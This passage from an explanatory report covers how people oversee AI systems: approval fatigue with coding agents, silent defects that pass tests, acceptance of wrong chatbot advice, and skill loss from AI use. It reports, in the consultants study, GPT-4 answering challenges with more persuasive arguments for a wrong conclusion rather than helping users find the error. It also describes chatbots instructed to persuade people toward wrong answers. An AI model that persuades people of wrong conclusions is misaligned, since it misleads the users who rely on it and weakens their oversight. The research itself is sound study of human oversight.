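Her decisions became less accurate with the better AI, even though she did what was best for her both times. An employer who loses more than she does from a bad hire would still want her to study the résumé. The employer then has a problem with her incentives, and calling her complacent doesn't help solve it.

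### Overseeing an AI agent

The recruiters had one recommendation to consider at a time. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps with little human involvement, may edit dozens of files and run hundreds of commands before anyone sees the result. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than a person can meaningfully review them. Many agents ask permission before they act, and users who get repeated requests can develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they are approving. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would do what its plan described or that code was correct because it had passed its tests. Their position paper draws these findings together but doesn't test how common they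 are.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured some of this directly in a controlled experiment, reported in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. On two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before submitting it. They told participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

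People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study has results. They missed or failed to fix the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The study also recorded what people did before they handed in the code, which shows where the 43 failures occurred:

| What happened | Failures |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
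| Did only general checks, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

Very few people accepted the code without checking it. The most common failure was using a check that could never have revealed the problem. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work wouldn't necessarily expose this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

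"Complacency" reasonably describes the six people who did nothing extra, and perhaps many of the 23 who did something generic. It doesn't describe someone who suspected a particular bug and tested for it but looked in the wrong place. Beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

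Seeing the agent fail may have helped people fix silent defects, though perhaps not for long. On two other tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the required checks. When a silent defect came straight after one of these failures, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the difference needs a larger test. But it resembles the 1993 result, in which people also watched less well after the machine had been behaving consistently.

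Participants also did better in the second half of the session, after the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions turned out. They fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects in the first half and 51 per cent in the second. The share of cases in which they did any extra checking barely changed (92 and 91 per cent), so a supervisor who counted checks would have missed the improvement. But their checks were better targeted, and they more often understood what they found. Practice could explain part of the improvement.

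### Complacency, or a sensible way to supervise?

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Although approval fatigue could explain this increase, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does in response to one message.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something needs correcting.

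Checking less after a system improves would be sensible in many cases. Suppose Carla takes two minutes to re-examine a mole that the classifier called benign, and would catch seven in ten of its mistakes. If one benign result in 100 is wrong, she has to re-examine about 143 moles to catch one mistake, which takes nearly five hours. If a new version is wrong only once in 1,000, catching one takes about 48 hours. Five hours may be well worth it to find a melanoma, but 48 hours might do more good elsewhere in the clinic, so she could be right to check less after the update.

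Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Interviewees said they checked more when the stakes were high and less once a system had done well for a while, and some admitted that when they were busy they might not notice they had stopped checking. One participant in the programming experiment thought the tasks too unimportant to be worth much effort, so the study may understate how carefully people check code that matters to them.

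We can't tell from Anthropic's figures which explanation is right. The rise in interruptions is smaller than it looks if experienced users give the agent longer jobs. If their turns contain twice as many actions, for example, their interruption rate of 9 per cent per turn is slightly lower per action than new users' 5 per cent. New users who approve each step can also refuse one without interrupting. And people who reach 750 sessions presumably found the agent useful, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

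Most importantly, the figures don't measure how many mistakes the agent made or how many its users caught. People who step in only when something looks wrong can miss mistakes that look fine, such as the silent defects in the programming study. People who often delegated work to agents were no better at finding those defects. Supervising by interruption therefore seems better suited to work in which errors quickly become obvious and can be undone. To find out whether experienced users have become better supervisors, researchers would need to compare how many errors of each kind they catch, and how long this takes them, with the same figures for people who approve every step.

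### What a forced-prediction log hides

A log that requires a first answer largely prevents automation complacency. Carla can't skip the photograph if she has to say what is in it, although she can look carelessly. Her log might show that she rejects half of the classifier's wrong results when her first answer is right, but when she isn't keeping the log, she may not examine the mole closely enough to disagree.

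The design that requires a first answer on a random half of cases can reveal this if the software also records, on both halves, what she opened. Suppose that in her 400 extra moles she enlarged the photograph like this:

| | Answer first | Advice shown immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 152 of 160 | 96 of 160 |
| Classifier wrong | 38 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| All moles | 190 of 200 (95%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

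The second column, which is closer to her ordinary practice, shows that she leaves 80 of 200 moles without a close look, whereas the first would suggest that she examines almost everything. Skipping moles could be a good use of her time if they were the ones the classifier was least likely to get wrong. But she enlarged the photograph for 60 per cent of the moles it got wrong and the same share of those it got right, so her choices aren't directing her attention to its mistakes. The hospital would still need to know how serious those mistakes were before calling her complacent.

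The log has a more basic problem when the AI is an agent, because there may be no single question for the person to answer first. The person could predict what a finished program should output for a particular input, then compare the agent's result with that prediction. This makes a good log entry and a good check, but it covers only the inputs the person thought of. In the programming study, people usually missed a defect because they hadn't thought of the right input.

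### What to record alongside it

The simplest extra measure is which sources a person opened, such as the enlarged photograph, the patient's history or the file that an agent changed. It works best if someone decides beforehand which sources a proper check needs, as in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues. Counting clicks alone can miss a lot. The recruiters with the 75 per cent AI spent 50 per cent longer on each résumé than those without AI, but made about the same number of clicks.

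Time is more informative, but harder to interpret. Dissanayake and colleagues compared several measures on the silent defects that people fixed and on those that they didn't:

| Measure | Fixed | Not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| How thoroughly they felt they had checked (1–5) | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Confidence in the finished code (1–5) | 4.2 to 4.3 | 3.9 to 4.1 |

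People who fixed a defect spent part of their time repairing it, so the five-minute difference isn't all checking. A hospital would have the same problem if it used Carla's time per mole, since arranging a biopsy takes longer than recording "benign". Measuring only the time until she reaches a decision would be better.

Typing is an unreliable measure of attention. People who were reading the code or working out what might go wrong typed nothing, so software that treats an idle keyboard as inattention could penalise the best checkers. A long pause can also mean that someone has left their desk.

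Participants' confidence barely distinguished the defects they fixed from those they missed. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but mainly for comparing the same person's checks rather than comparing different people. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect but not the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on the one they fixed. A log could ask for this rating after the final judgment and track changes from each person's usual answer.

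More elaborate equipment didn't help much. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart rate and breathing. Across the whole group, their eyes settled on fewer points per minute in tasks where they fixed the defect, but the pattern reversed among the 16 who fixed one defect and missed the other. The heart and breathing measures didn't distinguish fixed defects from missed ones.

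These measures can't replace a count of the faults that people catch. Someone can open every source, take their time and still misread the evidence, as happened with five of the silent defects. Where real faults are too rare to count, planted errors can supply more. The count and the record of checking are most useful together, because they distinguish people who didn't check from those who checked but missed the fault. The first group might need fewer competing tasks, while the second might need training to recognize the machine's mistakes.

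People may also behave differently if someone will read the record. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelance workers to categorise images. They chose an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. An HR evaluator's ratings helped decide who would be invited back at double the pay. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their final accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had changed their answers to match the AI's.

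Workers in the second group switched to the AI's answer less often (26.2 per cent of cases, compared with 30.5 per cent), and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they didn't get better at choosing when to switch. They had some reason to be cautious. When Almog later asked workers to rate each other, they penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer, even though they were paid for accuracy alone.

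A hospital that shows Carla's switch fraction to her manager could therefore make her reject good advice to look independent. If it shows her manager how long she spends on each mole, she may leave photographs open while she does something else. In Almog's experiment, telling workers that the evaluator knew about their strong track records didn't remove the effect, so reassurance may not be enough. It would be safer to give individual records only to the person they describe, and managers the department's totals.

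## What people do with wrong AI advice

In several recent experiments, researchers deliberately gave people wrong answers from a chatbot, and people accepted most of them. In some conditions, people gave up about nine in ten of their own answers. But in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people rejected the AI's wrong advice 80 per cent of the time when it contradicted them. These results differ partly because of how researchers count acceptance. The rest of the difference seems to depend mostly on how sure people were at first and whether the AI could give arguments for its answer.

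### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people think of ten. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult GPT-4o, a chatbot with hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation either way.

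In the first of three experiments, with 359 people, those who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. After consulting it, they gave its answer 93 per cent of the time when it was right and 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it, depended heavily on which answer it had:

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
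| No chatbot | 46% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 32% |

People with the chatbot also rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But they didn't record people's initial answers, so the 80 per cent includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. There were probably many of them, because the chatbot gave the most tempting wrong answer.

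The published figures allow a rough correction. They imply that people were right about 45 per cent of the time on puzzles where they did not consult the chatbot, almost the same as people who had no chatbot. On the puzzles where they did consult it, they would probably have been right about 46 per cent of the time unaided. When it gave them a wrong answer, they were right at most 20 per cent of the time. By this estimate, people lost about 56 per cent of the correct answers they would have given without the wrong advice, which is still a lot but well below 80 per cent.

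The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit cut unaided accuracy from 47 to 33 per cent, but people followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72 per cent of the time) as without it (75 per cent). Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71 per cent of puzzles right when its advice was right and 12 per cent when it was wrong.

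In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42 per cent of the wrong advice it asked for, compared with 20 per cent in the ordinary group. It also accepted slightly more of the correct advice (92 per cent, compared with 88 per cent). Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback only together, so either could have caused the improvement.

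The improvement looks smaller beside what the same people could do alone:

| | Ordinary group | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 42% | 64% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 31% | 46% |
| Share of correct answers lost | 28% | 29% |

Payment and feedback made people better at the puzzles, but access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers reduced correct answers by about the same proportion in both groups. This comparison is approximate because the unaided figures come from one puzzle per person.

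### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether people who don't know an answer decline to give one. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always got these details wrong. The first experiment queried the model live, and the later ones showed people one of three wrong answers it had given earlier. The researchers didn't ask people for an answer before showing them the advice.

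The three most striking results come from different parts of the research:

| | No AI | AI available | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 44% | 3% | Second experiment |
| Answered correctly | 27.5% | 9.2% | Unpaid groups, pooled |
| Confidence, out of 100 | 30 | 76 | Third experiment, unpaid groups |

In the third experiment, only 17 per cent of answers without AI were "I don't know" or equivalent. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for a confidence rating after every question encouraged people to guess. People also enter this rating in a forced-prediction log, so they should be able to enter "I don't know" as their initial judgment. Otherwise the log will record some guesses as opinions, and dropping a guess will count as abandoning an opinion.

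In the last three experiments, some participants earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. When the researchers repeated these terms before every question, people with AI declined 8 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent, and people without it 41 per cent instead of 32. Even so, paid participants with AI answered 16 per cent of the questions correctly and 76 per cent incorrectly, an expected loss of about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without AI.

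Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone who expects to get few of these questions right, and has generally found AI well informed about films, has good reason to take its answer. When the researchers put the questions to three newer models, including GPT-5.5, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. The experiments show that people didn't notice the errors and became much more confident, but not that trusting the AI was a bad policy given what they knew. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the advice is usually right.

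### An adviser that is wrong every time

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) recorded participants' initial answers to 30 two-choice questions, on subjects such as physics and probability, and their confidence from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. The researchers assigned the chatbot a correct or incorrect answer to argue for. Over the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's initial answer.

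In the first two experiments, with 251 students in total, the fifth question was one on which the student had felt especially unsure. Students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, while those in the second did not. They switched to the chatbot's answer on the fifth question this often:

| Chatbot's first four answers | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
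| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the chatbot's influence. But the high percentages should be discounted somewhat. The students' average confidence in these answers was just over 20 out of 100, and Jones and colleagues calculate that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. The chatbot was also right on about half of the final questions.

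The third experiment was a much harder test of the chatbot's influence. For each of 420 students, the researchers chose the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 out of 100 on average), and the AI always recommended the wrong answer. Some students talked with the AI, while others saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer.

| Feedback and earlier advice | Switched after conversation | Switched after hint |
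|---|---|---|
| Feedback, earlier advice right | 67% | 25% |
| Feedback, earlier advice wrong | 21% | 6% |
| No feedback, earlier advice right | 38% | 19% |
| No feedback, earlier advice wrong | 48% | 16% |

Every switch in this table is over-reliance in the strict sense, because the student gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Feedback protected students when the chatbot had previously been wrong, but it seems to have made them more likely to accept a wrong answer when the chatbot had previously been right. Students who had seen proof that its first four answers were correct accepted its first wrong answer 67 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for students who had seen no proof. A doctor who uses a good classifier and gets prompt biopsy results is in a similar position to the students who saw proof.

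The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone received feedback. On the last question, people switched to the chatbot's answer about 71 per cent of the time and to a human's about 48 per cent. When the adviser had given four right answers beforehand instead of two, the share who switched rose from 55 to 90 per cent for the chatbot but only from 45 to 51 per cent for a human. The human advisers were other participants, who often knew little about the question, and the chatbot's messages were about four times as long as theirs. So the comparison doesn't show that people would prefer a chatbot to a human expert.

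### Professionals and national security

Students answering trivia have little at stake. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts on a routine part of their work, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. The experts judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimates. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, so the wrong advice consisted of real mistakes.

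The experts gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.51. The average was 0.48 when they had unlimited time and 0.54 when they had ten seconds per image. Experts with more years of experience gave the advice less weight.

These figures are a variant of the weight of advice that judge-advisor researchers normally use. Rosbach and colleagues divided the distance an expert moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the AI's estimate. The result always falls between 0 and 1, even when the expert moves away from the AI's estimate. If an expert's first estimate is 40 per cent, the AI's is 60 and the expert's final estimate is 30, the usual formula gives −0.5, but this one gives 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 0.25.

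The two-week gap is another problem because experts may change an estimate simply by looking again, and the score counts any such change as reliance on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression, which gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and the expert's earlier estimate a weight of 0.55. But the expert's new estimate and the AI's estimate both tend towards the truth, so they would be correlated even if the AI had no influence.

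A common genetic test needs at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 assisted judgments, an expert moved an estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. AI advice can therefore do harm near an important threshold even when it brings estimates closer to the truth on average, as it did here.

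The researchers report a rate of 7 per cent, which is the 38 harmful changes as a share of all assisted judgments. They don't say how often an expert was right and the AI wrong, so the share of correct judgments that experts gave up in those cases could be much higher. There were 19 harmful changes with the time limit and 19 without it, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit, compared with 19 points without it.

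An earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with help from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most knowledge. A short introduction to AI might therefore make some people more likely to defer. However, the study compared people who already differed in knowledge and didn't test a course.

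### Why some people cling to their answers and others give them up

The chatbot experiments are easier to compare if we convert their results to the share of their own answers that people gave up. All the figures below come from groups without payment or feedback.

| Study and form of advice | Confidence without AI | Own answers given up |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues: conversation, unsure answers | 23 | 89% |
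| Marcoccia and colleagues: answer shown automatically | 30 | 74% |
| Shaw and Nave: chatbot consulted by choice | 65 | 56% |
| Jones and colleagues: conversation, confident answers | 95 | 38–48% |
| Jones and colleagues: one-line hint, confident answers | 95 | 16–19% |

The second and third rows are estimates from differences between groups, and the confidence figure in the second comes from another experiment with the same questions. The first row includes wrong initial answers as well as correct ones. Even so, people gave up fewer answers when they were more confident in them. The same pattern appears among individuals in the second and third experiments by Jones and colleagues, where each extra ten points of initial confidence went with about 24 per cent lower odds of switching.

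Difficulty therefore explains a good part of the conflict. Most people have little basis for their own answers about film details and trick puzzles, whereas a dermatologist looking at a mole can draw on training. But difficulty can't explain everything, because students in the third experiment were almost certain of their answers and still gave up 38 to 48 per cent of them after a conversation.

The AI's ability to argue seems to explain much of the remaining difference. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned students to a conversation or a hint, so the large gap between the last two rows is good evidence that conversation itself increases acceptance. Students who got only a hint and no feedback kept their answer more than 80 per cent of the time, much like people in Berger and colleagues' datasets, where the AI offered a classification but couldn't discuss it.

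Conversation also helped students tell good advice from bad. On the first four questions of the third experiment, students without feedback who disagreed with the chatbot switched 81 per cent of the time when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. With hints instead of conversation, they switched 25 per cent of the time when the advice was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. A hospital that replaced a chatbot's explanations with bare labels might prevent some over-reliance but lose many useful corrections.

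Questioning a chatbot isn't a dependable way to check its advice. *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (Randazzo et al., 2025) analysed the chat logs of 72 management consultants who had used GPT-4 on a business problem. When consultants challenged its output, GPT-4 often produced more arguments and data for its conclusion instead of helping them find the error. A consultant who asks "Are you sure?" may come away more convinced of a wrong answer. Looking up a figure in the original data would be a better test.

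Another possible explanation is that people who ask for advice have already decided to use it. This affects the numbers for Shaw and Nave, whose participants lost 56 per cent of their correct answers when they consulted a wrong chatbot, but only 31 per cent if we also count the puzzles on which they didn't consult it. It doesn't explain the film results of Marcoccia and colleagues. In their fourth experiment, people had to request the advice, and the unpaid group lost about 61 per cent of its correct answers when advice was available. In the fifth, the advice appeared automatically and the loss was about 74 per cent.

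Committing to an answer first is unlikely to be the main reason Jones and colleagues' results differ from Berger and colleagues', although some research on reactivity suggests that writing an answer down could make people cling to it. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments had all committed to an answer, and most still switched when they were unsure, though answering all 30 questions before any conversation may have weakened their attachment to each answer. In Berger and colleagues' work, people clung to their own judgment even in the datasets that contain no initial answers. This isn't decisive, because the method for those datasets can understate how often people accept advice.

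People often can't judge how accurate an AI usually is, which limits how much its accuracy affects whether they follow its advice. Berger and colleagues' participants resisted AIs that were right 77 per cent of the time, while students who got no feedback kept believing a chatbot that had been wrong every time. People seem to start with an expectation about each kind of system. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants sided with the chatbot in 83 per cent of its first disagreements, before they knew its record, compared with 50 per cent for human advisers.

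Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more gained more from its correct answers and lost more from its wrong ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports a similar pattern in people searching for information with a chatbot. Trust improved their accuracy when the chatbot was right and reduced it when the chatbot was wrong. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who enjoyed effortful thinking more, were less affected by whether the chatbot was right.

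### What this implies for everyday use

These experiments measure what happens when the advice is wrong, but the harm in everyday use also depends on how often it is wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people got 46 per cent of puzzles right alone, 71 per cent with a chatbot that was right and 32 per cent with one that was wrong. If those rates held, a chatbot would improve people's accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. With one that was right 95 per cent of the time, people would get an average of 69 per cent of puzzles right. Over 100 puzzles, its correct advice would lead to about 24 more right answers, and its wrong advice to less than one extra mistake.

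However, these experiments, like a log with many planted errors, could understate how often people accept a rare error from a system they have good reason to trust. On questions they were sure of, Jones and colleagues' students were most easily misled after watching the chatbot be right four times.

Other features of the experiments could exaggerate the problem. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave the wrong answers that people find most tempting, and Jones and colleagues instructed theirs to persuade. Participants had a few cents at stake, if anything, and in some experiments the researchers told them not to look anything up. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine can read the leaflet or ring a pharmacist. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people who rejected the AI's answer had checked it elsewhere, so their experiments can't show how much checking protects people.

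The pathology study is closer to Carla's situation than the chatbot experiments are because it used a real model's errors, though its measure of influence is weaker.

A more informative experiment would use real errors, mix them with correct advice at roughly their normal rate, and record people's initial answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* lists an earlier quiz study that did part of this. It mixed a chatbot's invented answers with correct ones and measured how well people told them apart, separately from how readily they accepted advice in general. At a realistic error rate, such an experiment would need thousands of answers, as a log does when the AI is rarely wrong.

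## Whether using AI weakens unaided skill

Carla's log showed that her unaided accuracy fell over a year, but not whether the classifier caused the decline. Several studies provide better evidence about the cause by comparing the test results of AI users with those of similar people who worked without AI.

If the AI users do worse, they may have lost a skill, learned more slowly than they would have without AI, or tried less hard once the help was gone. *AI as Teammate* (2026) uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill the person already had. People often cite all these studies as evidence of deskilling, but most of the experiments could only have detected slower learning or less effort.

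### When the AI disappears partway through

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Liu, Christian and colleagues, reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In two of them, people solved fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had a sidebar with GPT-5, which already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 11 or 12 problems, the assistant was removed without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment used the same design with reading comprehension.

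| Last three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Someone who couldn't do fractions would fail that test alone but could pass it by copying from GPT-5. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. If everyone removed had got the last three problems wrong, the full groups would have scored about 54 per cent without AI and 55 per cent with it. That assumption is extreme, but people who couldn't solve three of 12 easy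 problems probably wouldn't have scored much.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared and used the results to decide whom to exclude. This time they excluded 41 people from each group. They also gave the people without AI a sidebar showing solutions they had already seen, and removed it when the other group lost the AI. The gap shrank to six points but was still statistically significant (p = 0.019), and it is a better estimate of the AI's effect than the gap in the first experiment.

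Reduced effort probably explains some of the gap. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and there was no penalty for skipping a problem. But even if the people who had used AI would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment. They also made more mistakes on the problems they attempted. They had had less practice, since the others had just worked through 11 or 12 problems by themselves. Missed practice and reduced effort both seem more plausible than adults forgetting how to do fractions within 15 minutes. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so they can't say whether the effect lasted even a few hours.

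In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. They did worst, solving 65 per cent of the last problems, compared with 76 per cent for people who had asked for hints or clarification. All the groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start. But the comparison may be skewed because people chose how to use the assistant. Those who said they had ignored it scored 89 per cent, 12 points more than people who never had it, although both had worked unaided. Having an assistant they didn't use presumably didn't improve their skill, so they were probably better at fractions, or more determined, from the start. Similar differences could account for part of the low score among people who used it to get answers.

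### Assistants that hold back the answer

Randomly assigning how people use AI is a fairer way to test whether the manner of use matters. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) did this with 704 people in the UK, again using fractions. The assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only if someone explicitly asked for it. On a later test without help, people who had used this assistant got 62 per cent right, compared with 65 per cent for people who had practised without AI.

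That difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't contradict the earlier experiments. A rough 95 per cent interval runs from 11 points worse with AI to 5 points better, which includes the six-point loss. The assistant may also have done less harm because people relied on it less. Fewer than 40 per cent ever asked for a complete answer, and Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask deterred some people.

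After each problem, some participants also saw a short note about how they had been using the assistant and what that meant for their practice. The note didn't tell them to change anything. People who got these notes asked for complete answers less often, and they averaged about 66 per cent on the final test, compared with 60 per cent for others who had the assistant. Because the researchers assigned the notes at random, this is better evidence than the comparison between hint-seekers and answer-seekers. It isn't conclusive, because although the result was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.03), the ordinary 95 per cent interval just includes no effect. Awarding more points for using less help made people use the assistant less without detectably improving their test scores.

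Skipping practice can harm schoolchildren learning new material more than adults revising fractions. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), nearly 1,000 high-school pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version designed to protect their learning, or no AI. According to PsyPost, the experiment ran at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions.

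The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but its users later scored 17 per cent lower without it than pupils who had never had AI. These are relative changes, so if pupils without AI averaged 60 marks, the chatbot users would have averaged about 50. The guided tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely avoided the later harm. It doesn't seem to have improved learning, though, since KQED reports that its users only matched the test scores of pupils who had practised alone. A school that judged the tools by practice scores alone would have overestimated how much mathematics both of them taught.

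The pupils seem to have had the same trouble judging their progress. Maier and colleagues note that those with the unrestricted chatbot didn't recognise that their later performance had suffered. The pupils were learning topics from their current course, so the experiment shows that they learned less, not that they lost something they already knew.

### Learning a new tool

Programmers learning an unfamiliar tool can be in the same position as the pupils. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked developers to write two features using Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. According to Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did the work, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the code for them. Minutes later, everyone took a quiz without the assistant.

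The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent. The AI group's score was therefore 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower in relative terms, though Anthropic's summary calls it "17% lower". The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The widest gap in scores was on questions about finding errors, the skill a programmer most needs when checking AI-written code. One explanation is that people without AI ran into more errors while they worked and had to fix them.

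Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the coding or the debugging averaged under 40 per cent, while the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent, about the same as people without AI. The highest average, 86 per cent, came from only two people, who generated code and then asked questions about it. Anthropic says this part of the analysis can't establish cause.

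*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, the logic-puzzle study by Wu, Belem and colleagues, comes closer to measuring what the successful users were doing. Its 124 participants used clues to put six objects in order. For 20 minutes, some could accept a small penalty to see where one object belonged. The researchers randomised the size of the penalty and tested everyone without help before and after this period.

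All three groups got faster, improving by 1.95 correct placements a minute without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. We would expect this order if easy help slows learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the no-AI and cheap-help groups was significant only at a lenient threshold (one-sided p < 0.10). By the end all three groups were equally accurate, though the cheap-help group was slower, taking 112 seconds a puzzle compared with 92 for the no-AI group.

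People who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more, although the 95 per cent interval barely excludes zero. The number of times they asked didn't predict improvement. One extra minute of independent work out of the 20 was associated with about 1.5 per cent higher accuracy later and 2.5 per cent shorter solving times. Nobody assigned people to think for longer, so the pattern could also be due to keener or more able participants. If the link is causal, a forced-prediction log might protect some skill as well as measure it, because it makes people work on the case before they see the answer.

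### Alerts and instructions in chess

An AI can also help by pointing out that a decision is important and letting the person make it. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared this with direct advice in full games of chess played by about 300 people from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it marked the same moments as critical without suggesting a move. In the rest, it gave no help.

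Seeing the best move helped players most on that move, but over the next few moves they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Players who received an alert played better on the moves that followed. Both kinds of help improved overall results, so the later mistakes didn't cancel out the benefit of seeing the best move.

Poulidis and colleagues think the recommendation interrupted players' concentration and reduced their effort. Their phrase "uncharted waters" comes close to another possible explanation. A player who makes a move she wouldn't have found herself reaches a position she hasn't planned for, and may find it harder to play even if she tries as hard as before. In either case the effect isn't lost skill, because players don't forget how to play chess during a game.

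Alerts gave expert players over 70 per cent of the benefit they got from being shown the move, while weaker players gained less from the alerts. An experienced dermatologist like Carla might therefore find a classifier that flagged a mole's border for a second look nearly as useful as one that displayed "malignant", and she would still make the diagnosis herself. A trainee given the same alert might not know what to look for.

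### Three months with patent lawyers

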